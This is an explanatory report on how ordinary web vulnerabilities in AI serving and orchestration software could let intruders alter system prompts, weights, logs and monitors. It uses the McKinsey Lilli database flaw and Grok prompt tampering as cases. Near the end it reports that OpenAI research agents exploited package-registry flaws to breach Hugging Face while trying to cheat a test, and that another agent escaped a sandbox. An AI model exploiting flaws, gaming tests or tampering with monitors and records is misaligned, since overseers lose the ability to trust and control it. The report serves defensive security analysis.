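# Ordinary web vulnerabilities in AI serving and orchestration software as an alignment risk

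## What software runs an AI model, and which flaws count as ordinary?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, it needs other software: a program that loads the weights onto graphics processors and computes replies, services that check who may use the model, and databases that hold its instructions and records. Most of this is ordinary networked software with the same kinds of flaws as a web shop or a payroll system.

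The familiar worry about such flaws is that an outsider will steal customer data, passwords or the model's weights, but the same access sometimes also lets the outsider change the system. Someone who can rewrite the model's instructions, replace its weights, edit its records or switch off the programs that monitor it can make the system behave in ways its operator never intended, while the operator goes on trusting it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and operators intend, so an ordinary web vulnerability may also be an alignment risk. The severity of that risk depends on which flaws give write access to which parts of the system, and therefore on how those parts are connected.

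### One request, from the customer to the log

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks why a payment failed. The bank's web application receives the question and puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, such as to answer only questions about accounts and never give investment advice.

In a larger deployment the application then sends both texts to an AI gateway, a service between applications and models that routes requests, stores the keys to outside AI providers and often applies safety filters. *Life of a Request* describes the steps a request goes through in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The gateway checks that the caller's key is valid and within budget, then limits how many requests the caller may send. A router picks one of several copies of the model, tries another if that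 one fails, and can fall back to a different group of models. The application asks for a model by name, and the gateway's settings determine which model that name refers to. LiteLLM can also filter requests and responses, for instance to mask personal data. Such a filter is a simple monitor, which is a program, often itself a model, that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them.

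The gateway sends the request either to an outside company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to an inference server that the bank runs itself. An inference server loads a model's weights and answers requests with the model's outputs. LiteLLM's *VLLM* covers the second arrangement, with the gateway in front of a self-hosted copy of vLLM, an open-source inference server. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for Python projects that use any of five serving frameworks. vLLM was the most popular and the most adopted, and few projects combined it with another framework. Public repositories are an imperfect guide to what banks run in private, but the result suggests that a flaw in vLLM would affect many installations.

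Before answering the customer, the model may output a request to look up the payment. An agent framework then handles the request. This is software, such as LangChain or Langflow, that lets a model call tools and carry out multi-step tasks. It runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model through the gateway. The framework usually holds the credentials for the tools, so it is where the model's text turns into an action on another system.

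The gateway writes its records after the customer has the reply. LiteLLM does this in the background so that database writes don't slow the request down. A customer can therefore read and act on an answer before any record of it exists.

### Where the weights, prompts and records sit

Two more pieces of software help determine which model the assistant uses, but they take no part in answering the customer. An experiment tracker is a server that records training runs, evaluation results and model versions. A model registry records which model file is approved for deployment. MLflow, an open-source product, does both jobs.

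MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes a tracking server in front of two stores. A database holds metadata about each run, and an artifact store, often in the cloud, holds large files, including model weights. MLflow's *Backend Stores* says the database also holds parameters, metrics and identifiers for traces, which are step-by-step records of what a model or agent did. The model registry needs the database too. Several teams can share one server for their experiments, registered models, prompts and files. On Databricks, a commercial data platform built partly around MLflow, the registry connects to the service that puts models online, which records requests and responses for monitoring.

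| Part | Where it usually sits | Software that can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model files on disk or in cloud storage, with a working copy in the inference server's memory | Experiment tracker, storage service, inference server |
| System prompt | The application's code or database, or a prompt registry | Application, experiment tracker |
| Approved model version | The model registry's database | Experiment tracker |
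| Evaluation results | The experiment tracker's database | Experiment tracker |
| Logs of live use | The gateway's database or an outside logging service | Gateway, logging service |
| Monitor settings | The gateway's configuration, or the application's code | Gateway, application |

The biggest difference between operators is where the weights are stored. If the bank rents its model from an outside provider, the weights are on the provider's machines, and a flaw in the bank's own software does not expose them. The system prompt, the bank's logs and its monitor settings are exposed whether the bank rents the model or hosts it.

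According to MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, each saved version of a prompt is immutable, but applications can refer to a prompt by an alias, a label such as "production" that points at one version. Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed apps* explains that a team can change the live prompt by pointing the alias at a newer version, without changing the application's code. This is convenient, but it also means that the assistant's behaviour can change while the code that reviewers look at stays the same.

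LiteLLM also lets administrators of its paid edition change monitor settings. They can set filters for a particular key or team, and turn off logging for a team that must not keep records for privacy reasons. These functions are legitimate, but they put control over what is filtered and recorded inside a networked service with an administrator's login, the kind of service that ordinary flaws expose.

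### Reading, changing and stopping

Security specialists sort the damage from a flaw into losses of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so stealing the weights breaches it. Availability means that the service is there when people need it, so crashing the inference server breaches it. Integrity is the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", in the words of FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams. An unauthorised change to weights, prompts, outputs, logs or monitors, called alteration here, is a loss of integrity.

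A flaw counts as ordinary if it could just as well appear in software that has nothing to do with AI. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model by hiding instructions in text it will read. The six classes below are flaws in the code around the model, and web developers knew about all of them long before language models existed.

Path traversal lets a request reach files outside the folder it was meant to stay in. An outsider can read configuration, stored passwords or model files if the faulty function serves files, and may be able to overwrite them if it saves files.

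Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an outsider choose the addresses to which a server sends requests. Because the server is inside the network, the outsider can use it to read from internal services or from the cloud provider's metadata service, which may hand out credentials. The outsider can also write data if an internal service accepts commands without checking who sent them, or if the stolen credentials allow it. Inference servers are exposed because many fetch images and audio from addresses supplied in a request, and vLLM's *Security* guide warns operators to restrict which sites the server may contact.

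An authentication bypass lets someone use a protected function without valid credentials. The function determines what they can read or write. On a gateway's administrative pages, that could be the provider keys, the routing and the filters.

In an SQL injection, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. An attacker can usually use this to read private tables, and can also change or delete rows if the program's database account has write permission. In an AI deployment, those tables may hold prompts, access keys, evaluation results or logs.

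Deserialization turns a saved file or network message back into working objects. It is unsafe when the data can carry instructions that run during loading, as it can in pickle, the built-in Python format used for many older machine-learning models. Whoever supplies the data then gets remote code execution, which means they can run their own program on someone else's server over a network and access everything that server can read or write.

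Missing default authentication is the simplest of the six. The software comes with no login switched on, so the operator must keep strangers off the network. Anyone who can reach the software can do whatever a legitimate user can. vLLM is a partial example, because its access key protects only some of the server's functions, and those left open include one for updating the model's weights. vLLM's guide advises operators not to rely on the key alone and to place a proxy that admits only approved requests in front of the server. *Security Considerations*, the guidance for Intel's OpenVINO inference server, likewise leaves encryption and user authorisation to a proxy.

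It is debatable whether missing authentication is a flaw when the developers have documented it, since an operator who follows their advice faces little risk from it. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, but it affects vulnerability counts because public lists often omit behaviour that the developers intended. Those lists therefore probably understate how much of the stack an outsider can reach.

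### The public lists: CVE and KEV

The main list of disclosed vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which has run since 1999. Each disclosed vulnerability gets an identifier made of a year and a number, with a short description and the affected versions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, operates the system with government funding. The identifier gives vendors, researchers and operators a common name for the flaw, but does not indicate how bad the flaw is or whether attackers have used it.

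For example, CVE-2026-64849 (CVE Program, *MLflow*, 2026), published on 17 August 2026, describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in MLflow. An outsider without an account could make the tracking server contact internal or cloud metadata services and could read the responses. The flaw affects every version before 3.15.0, which fixes it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA set it up in 2021 alongside an order that federal bodies patch the listed flaws by fixed dates. KEV status is still a factor in how urgently those bodies must act, under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June. CISA added the MLflow flaw to the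 catalogue on 19 August, two days after the flaw was published, because attackers were already using it.

A KEV listing is strong evidence that somebody exploited a flaw, but much weaker evidence of what they did with it. In the MLflow record, CISA lists the exploitation as active, the attack as automatable and the technical impact as partial. An intruder could have read a password, changed a model or only looked around, and the record does not show which. A flaw's absence from the catalogue also proves little, because attacks can go unnoticed or unreported.

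### How the severity score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST owns, rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the MLflow record uses version 3.1, whose arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

An analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed value. Four concern how easy the attack is. For a flaw that an outsider can reach over a network (0.85), with no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from a legitimate user (0.85), the formula gives:

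Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Three more questions concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, C, I and A below. Each scores 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The formula combines them into one number, the impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The last question, scope, is whether the damage stays within the faulty program's security boundary or spreads to systems that another authority protects. The MLflow flaw changes scope because the fault lies in the tracker while the information leaks from other services. A changed scope requires a different impact formula and a further multiplier of 1.08.

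The table shows that flaw, which is rated in the record as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. It also shows a hypothetical flaw that is just as easy to reach but stays within one program and only lets an outsider rewrite data.

| Step | MLflow SSRF flaw | Hypothetical write-only flaw |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568 | 1 − 1 × 0.44 × 1 = 0.56 |
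| Impact | 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Total | 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29 | 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48 |
| Score, rounded up to one decimal | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The formula gives the same weight to reading and writing. If the hypothetical flaw let an outsider read everything and change nothing, the 0.56 would move from I to C and the score would still be 7.5. Swapping the MLflow flaw's two ratings would also leave its score at 9.3. Someone who sorts vulnerabilities by score alone therefore cannot tell a flaw that leaks system prompts from one that rewrites them.

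CVSS offers a partial remedy. An operator can calculate an adjusted score, called the environmental score, that gives more weight to whatever matters most in its own setting. If the bank rates integrity as highly important, the 0.56 for integrity is multiplied by 1.5, which raises the ISS to 0.84 and the write-only flaw's score from 7.5 to 9.3. The read-only flaw stays at 7.5. But vendors and databases typically publish only the base score, and operators must think of alteration as a risk before they will make the adjustment.

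The adjusted score also covers only harm to the attacked program and its data. FIRST places threats to life or property outside what CVSS measures. A flaw that lets an outsider rewrite a system prompt could get the same base score whether the model drafts product descriptions or advises nurses on doses. The score leaves out what the altered system then says to people or does through its tools. This limit is reasonable for a scoring system that also has to work for printers and payroll software, but even an accurate score leaves the alignment question open.

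### Three grades of evidence

Severity scores and exploitation lists describe flaws, but the claims of interest here are usually about effects, namely that someone could use a particular flaw to change a particular part of an AI system. The strength of evidence for these claims varies considerably, so this report uses three terms to distinguish them. An alteration is *observed* if it happened in a real attack, *demonstrated* if researchers have shown it working, and *inferred* if it follows from the access that a flaw gives but nobody has publicly shown it.

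MITRE has a similar scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as feasible once it has worked in research, demonstrated once it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and realized once an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE has since added a filter for these levels to the ATLAS website (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The two lower levels both fall under "demonstrated" in the three-word scheme, and ATLAS has no level for inferred techniques. A catalogue of techniques that work doesn't need one, but a survey of ordinary flaws does, because a vulnerability notice often establishes that an outsider could write to a file or a database without covering the AI system that depends on it.

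Each grade applies to a claim about a flaw's effect, so one flaw can have several grades. Exploitation of the MLflow SSRF flaw is observed, since CISA lists it. Based on the CVE record and the KEV listing, the claim that an intruder could then change a registered model is only inferred, because it would depend on what the tracker could reach and what any credentials found there allowed.

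## Why would altering an AI system be an alignment problem, and who would want to do it?

An intruder who replaces a registered model has committed a break-in, and it isn't obvious why alignment researchers should care about it more than about any other break-in. The case that they should has four premises:

1. Confidence in a model's behaviour comes from tests on a particular combination of weights, prompts and monitors.
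2. That confidence carries over to the system people actually use only if it is the same combination, and if the test records are true.
3. Ordinary software flaws can let someone change the combination or falsify the records.
4. Someone has a reason to do it.

If all four premises hold, an outsider can make the evidence for a system's good behaviour worthless while everyone goes on relying on it. The first two premises are fairly well supported, but the third depends on the product and the flaw, and the fourth depends on the attacker.

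### What a safety test covers

Developers can't yet confirm that a model will behave well by inspecting its weights, so they rely heavily on testing its behavior. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that test results can depend on the system prompt, the documents the system looks up, the filters against misuse, the serving software and even the hardware, as well as the weights. They call this combination a configuration, and they split any safety claim into two parts. The first is that some configuration behaved well under test, and the second is that the system someone uses later is that same configuration. A careful test can establish the first part without establishing the second.

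The instructions and software around a model's weights can greatly affect its behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tries to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is one company's measurement of one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that much of the protection can come from parts that an operator can change without retraining the model.

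*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found smaller and less regular effects. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, which is code that organises a model's work into steps or shares it among several copies. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under this scaffold and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Some of this is a measurement artefact, because the scaffold dropped the answer options from most multiple-choice questions before passing them to the model's working copies.

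A configuration change often has little effect, but it is hard to predict which changes will have a large one, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. These were also the kind of changes engineers make for ordinary reasons, whereas an attacker would choose a change for its effect, so the small averages are not very reassuring.

### When the tested and deployed systems differ

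A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) presents one that depends on how the system is configured. Its conclusion holds only if the developer keeps the safeguards in place, the tested safeguards are no more effective than the ones in use, and the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.

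*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of about four person-months that found gaps in Google DeepMind's published case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. One objection is that test results for one version do not transfer to the next unless the company controls the changes in between. The paper illustrates this with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage was an accident, but an intruder with the same route into those computers could presumably have done at least as much damage.

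The reviewers also object that DeepMind's case doesn't consider that an attacker might tamper with the testing software. An intruder who changed a failed test to a pass in the bank's experiment tracker could mislead the bank without altering the model. The bank would then deploy the same model it tested, wrongly believing that it had passed.

A deployed system can differ from the one that was tested even when nobody attacks it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that users saw the same model name throughout. They also analysed 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its responses, covering six model names over two months. None of the names corresponded to a stable configuration, not even the dated versions that customers choose to avoid such changes.

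*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looks at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven publish numerical safety results. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one those results describe.

Unannounced changes happen all the time, and most do no great harm. An intruder's change is riskier because the operator may not know there is anything to test or reverse, whereas a company that makes a legitimate change knows about it and can do both. Routine changes also give the intruder some cover, because a customer who notices odd behaviour will probably put it down to an update.

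These findings concern what outsiders can check, and an operator with its own servers can check much more. For example, a bank that hosts an open model can compare its copy with the published original, which it can't do with a model it rents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bank also may not control when the provider updates a rented model.

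### Where ordinary flaws come in

An outsider who exploits a flaw to gain the privileges of a gateway, experiment tracker or inference server can make any change to the configuration or records that the service can normally make. Researchers have begun to include this in their threat models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) proposes a way to check which model a coding agent is using, and it assumes that a dishonest provider, a dishonest reseller or a compromised router could substitute another model. This assumption is not evidence that such a substitution has happened through a compromised router.

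Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry about attackers who replace a model with one they trained separately. They also mention replacing the system prompt, perhaps with one that contains the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker during training. But they rank most direct tampering with weights below poisoning the training data, because they think such tampering is easy to detect. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record its error at each point, so random damage to the weights stands out.

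This is convincing for crude damage at a company that trains its own models, but less so for a bank that downloaded a finished model and has no training records to compare. It also doesn't cover swapped models, which may perform well on normal tasks, and Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for those.

### Alteration compared with theft

Work on protecting AI models from intruders has so far concentrated on theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, considers thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and sets out five levels of security. A RAND follow-up extended the framework to the research insights behind the models, with 44 ways to attack, again with the aim of keeping secrets from outsiders. The emphasis made sense, since the weights of a leading model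 are expensive to produce and the developer can't regain control of a stolen copy. But Banerjee and Aarne complain that nobody has drawn up an equivalent framework for integrity.

Some defenses against the theft of model weights also protect against tampering. Someone who can't get into the store that holds the weights can neither copy nor replace them. Other defenses help only against theft. For example, a cap on how much data can leave the network would slow down a thief copying a very large file, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from sending in a new one-paragraph system prompt.

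| | Theft of weights | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The developer, then anyone the thief uses the model against | The operator, and people who rely on the system's answers or actions |
| How long it lasts | Permanently, because nobody can recall a copy | Until someone restores the right version, though the effects of earlier answers and actions remain |
| How visible it is | The original is unchanged, so signs appear mainly in network traffic and access records | The changed part differs from the right one, but somebody has to compare them |

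Undoing what an altered model or prompt did may take longer than restoring it. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers corrupt a popular American coding agent so that it writes subtle security holes. The developer finds out nine months later. By then every program the agent helped to update is suspect, and replacing the model fixes none of them. The scenario assumes that nearly all new code comes from a few agents, but a bank whose assistant had given customers wrong advice for a month would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

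How easy an alteration is to detect depends on the attacker's goal. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in routine performance tests, but a subverted model may do well on them and misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or comes from a certain customer.

### Is theft worse, and is this just security?

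For an ordinary organisation that uses AI, alteration is often a larger risk than theft. A bank that runs an open model or rents a closed one has no secret weights to lose, but an intruder could still change its system prompt, filters or logs. Theft is probably worse for the few companies that own the most capable models, since they can't recall a stolen copy, and one such theft would probably do more harm than most alterations.

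The objection that this is just ordinary computer security has some force. The remedies are mostly standard security measures, such as patches, logins and access limits, and calling a flaw an alignment risk doesn't make it easier to fix. Altering a system also isn't an alignment problem if "alignment" refers only to the dispositions that training gives a model. Under that definition, a model that obeys a forged system prompt is as aligned as it was before.

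But the people who decide whether an AI system is safe to use rely on tests and monitors, so they need to know when those no longer apply. People who treat the flaw purely as a security issue may rank it by its CVSS score alone, and people who work only on the model may assume that the software around it is trustworthy. The result can be that neither group checks whether the flaw undermines a safety claim. This problem exists under either definition of alignment, so whether we call it an alignment problem matters less than it first seems.

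### Who has a reason to do it

Criminals have the weakest motive to alter an AI system. An intruder who controls an inference server can profit more easily by selling the access keys on it, or by using its graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, than by slightly changing a chatbot's answers. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main attackers for this reason. They do consider a scheme in which criminals bias a model that investment funds use and then trade ahead of its recommendations, but the criminals would have to predict how the model would affect real trades, time their own trades and evade regulators.

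That reasoning depends partly on how much effort alteration takes, and this part applies best to elaborate attacks such as poisoning training data. Rewriting a prompt through an unprotected administrative page takes no knowledge of machine learning. Even a small change might be profitable if the assistant handles payments or tells customers where to send money. Criminals therefore can't be ruled out, although alteration for profit will probably stay rare as long as stealing is so much easier.

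States have aims that are hard to achieve by theft. An intelligence service might want a rival's analysts to rely on a system that underestimates its own country's forces, or a rival's drones to ignore certain targets. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, partly because of earlier sabotage such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. They thought sabotage to make AI models less capable was still unlikely, because weapons programmes did not yet depend enough on AI.

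In their view, states hold back because getting caught has serious consequences and because even a rich state has a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws, which it won't waste on minor targets. Ordinary published flaws weaken both of these restraints. Using one takes nothing from the stock, and it doesn't identify the attacker, since thousands of other people could have used it too.

Insiders need such flaws less than anyone because they already have legitimate access. But a flaw can still help an engineer change a system they can't log in to, or make the change look like an outsider's work. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely and the threat of prosecution the main deterrent.

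That deterrent is weaker at the top of an organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. They recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve particular people. A secretly loyal system would appeal to a would-be ruler because it would obey orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

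A secret loyalty offers an attacker more than any other alteration discussed here, but it is only loosely connected to web vulnerabilities. Giving a model such a loyalty takes training, which a chief executive could arrange without exploiting a vulnerability. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne also judged that models were not yet capable enough to scheme on someone's behalf. Web vulnerabilities matter more for audits, because someone who can swap the approved model after the auditors have finished, or edit the results they rely on, doesn't have to build a loyalty that survives inspection.

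AI systems are the newest potential attackers. A misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shares its aims. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models of the time probably couldn't carry out such an attack, but events soon weakened at least part of that judgement. In July 2026, without anyone directing them to, OpenAI's research agents used flaws in a package registry, a server that supplies software components, during an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

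The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI says a main reason for the intrusion was that they were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Its account does not mention changes to any model's weights, prompts or monitors. The incident is therefore evidence that AI agents will exploit software flaws on their own initiative, but it is still an inference that they would alter another AI system. The inference is plausible because an agent seeking a high score has an obvious reason to tamper with the program that calculates the score or the database that stores it. Barrett and colleagues had already warned in April that a model working inside a company could sabotage the software that tests it.

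Operators can't assume that they would notice in time. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The company then tightened its controls, but on 20 September another agent got out of a closed test environment, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

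## Could a flaw in an application let someone rewrite its prompts?

A system prompt is usually a few paragraphs of plain text, so it is probably the easiest part of a deployed AI system to alter. An intruder only needs write access to the text, and whether a web flaw gives them that access depends mostly on where the operator stores it.

### Where operators keep prompts

The bank from the earlier example could write its system prompt into the application's source code. Changing the prompt would then work like changing any other part of the program. A developer edits the text, a colleague reviews it, and a new release puts it on the bank's servers. Controls are a little looser if the prompt is in a configuration file, because someone with server access can edit the file and restart the application, but many teams review changes to these files too. xAI publishes the prompts for its chatbot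 Grok as template files in a public code repository.

Other teams store the prompt as a row in a database, and the application fetches it when a conversation begins. The bank's compliance staff can then reword the rule about investment advice without waiting for the next release. But anyone else who can update that row can change the instructions for every later conversation. No program file changes, so code review won't catch the edit. A prompt registry has the same weakness, since anyone who can move the "production" label to another version of the prompt can change the instructions the application uses.

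| Where the prompt is | How the operator normally changes it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Edit, review and release | Control of the server or of the release process |
| Configuration file | Edit the file and reload the application | A flaw that lets them overwrite files, or control of the server |
| Database | Save new text through an administrative page | SQL injection with write permission, or access to that page |
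| Prompt registry | Save a new version and move the label | Access to the registry or to its database |

Someone with write access to a database can change more than the prompt. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that applications may keep routing rules and document-search settings in the same editable form. Changing those can alter a model's answers even if its instructions stay the same.

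Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, describe three ways to reach the prompt of a running system: exploiting a known flaw in the application, exploiting a flaw in a library it depends on, and intercepting traffic between the application and the model. They also consider software that arrives with a malicious prompt already in it, similar to the instructions an outsider planted in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. They did not carry out any of these break-ins, and their experiments assume that the attacker already has access. The work therefore provides evidence about what an altered prompt does, but it does not measure how often a web flaw would let someone alter one.

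### McKinsey's Lilli

The closest public example of such a flaw involves Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. Staff use it to analyse documents and search the firm's past research. The main account is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026 by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing.

CodeWall had pointed an AI agent at Lilli on 28 February, giving it no login or inside knowledge. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's functions, 22 of which required no credentials. One of these saved users' search queries to a database and had an SQL injection flaw. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the run cost $20 in model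 usage. He also said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

CodeWall reports that the agent found 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, as well as 3.68 million passages from the research that Lilli uses to answer questions. A second flaw let the agent see what individual employees had searched for.

CodeWall says Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and that an attacker could have rewritten them through the same flaw with a single command. It suggests the consequences could include subtly wrong financial advice, confidential information slipped into answers, and the removal of safety rules. It does not report that its agent changed a prompt.

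The phrase "95 writable system prompts" comes from Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, whom The Stack quotes. CodeWall itself reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, in a category that covers both system prompts and model settings. It lists these among the things the agent found beyond the database, so it is unclear how many of the 95 were prompts and how many of those an outsider could have changed.

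CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. It says that by the next day McKinsey had closed all the open functions, taken a development system offline and blocked access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data.

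### What the public record establishes

McKinsey's statement confirms that Lilli had a vulnerability, but it doesn't mention prompts or write access. Price says that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the passage about prompts, which gives that passage a little support.

Most of the remaining detail comes only from CodeWall, which has a commercial interest in a dramatic story. D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests its agent sent, so outsiders can't verify every step or count. He thinks the record does support the general account of a chain of familiar web flaws that reached an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the exposure of messages, files and prompts as alleged.

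CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts conflict less than they appear to, as the security analyst Edward Kiledjian explains in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what its agent could have reached, whereas McKinsey's statement is about what somebody actually accessed. The 46.5 million messages might be a count of database rows, most of which the agent never opened, in which case both accounts could be true.

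The faulty function saved search queries, so it could write to at least one table. Whether it could also write to the table of prompts depends on the permissions McKinsey gave it, and CodeWall published no evidence on this beyond its general claim of full access. The claim about prompts is plausible because many applications use one database account for everything.

Access to Lilli's database has therefore been demonstrated, but the ability to rewrite its prompts is only inferred. The lack of direct proof isn't surprising, since a test would have meant changing the advice that thousands of consultants were receiving. CodeWall says it limited its testing to what it needed to confirm each flaw. Kiledjian doubts that McKinsey's disclosure policy clearly permitted even that much testing on a live database.

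He also disputes CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Databases can record every change, and some organisations keep and compare versions of their prompts. The claim is more defensible if CodeWall means that the usual signs of a break-in, such as altered program files, would be missing. An operator who watches only for those signs could easily overlook a new prompt.

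### What happened when someone changed Grok's prompt

xAI had at least two unauthorised changes to a live system prompt, in February and May 2025. They show how an altered prompt can affect a model's public behaviour, but they are not evidence about web flaws because both changes came from inside the company.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed it. Review therefore only partly protects prompts that a company handles like code,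 since reviewers can overlook a single sentence of plain English.

The second change was much more conspicuous. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that, as a result, people who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance received long answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. When users objected, Grok sometimes apologised and then returned to the subject.

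xAI said that whoever made this change had circumvented its review process. It promised extra checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. It did not name the person or explain how they got past the review.

The altered prompt may also have affected answers on another subject. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that a reported instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could have caused this, but xAI didn't confirm the link. If the suggestion is right, the person who writes a malicious prompt may not foresee all its effects.

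Users discovered both changes quickly, helped in February by being able to read the prompt and in May by absurd answers that anyone on X could see. An internal tool like Lilli has fewer users, and they may have no way to see the prompt. A change that slightly tilted its advice on one type of investment could go unnoticed for much longer.

Publishing prompts helps only if the published text is the one in use. In July 2025 xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's system prompt for another set of offensive answers, this time antisemitic. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the published history of the prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Parts of the system other than the prompt can also change. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

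### How far a changed prompt moves a model

Developers train models to follow the system prompt because it is the operator's main means of control. A model normally can't tell who wrote the prompt, so it treats an intruder's version as the operator's. The main protection left inside the model is safety training, which teaches it to refuse some instructions even from the operator. Experiments suggest that this training works fairly well against blatantly harmful prompts in some recent models, but much less well against prompts that look harmless.

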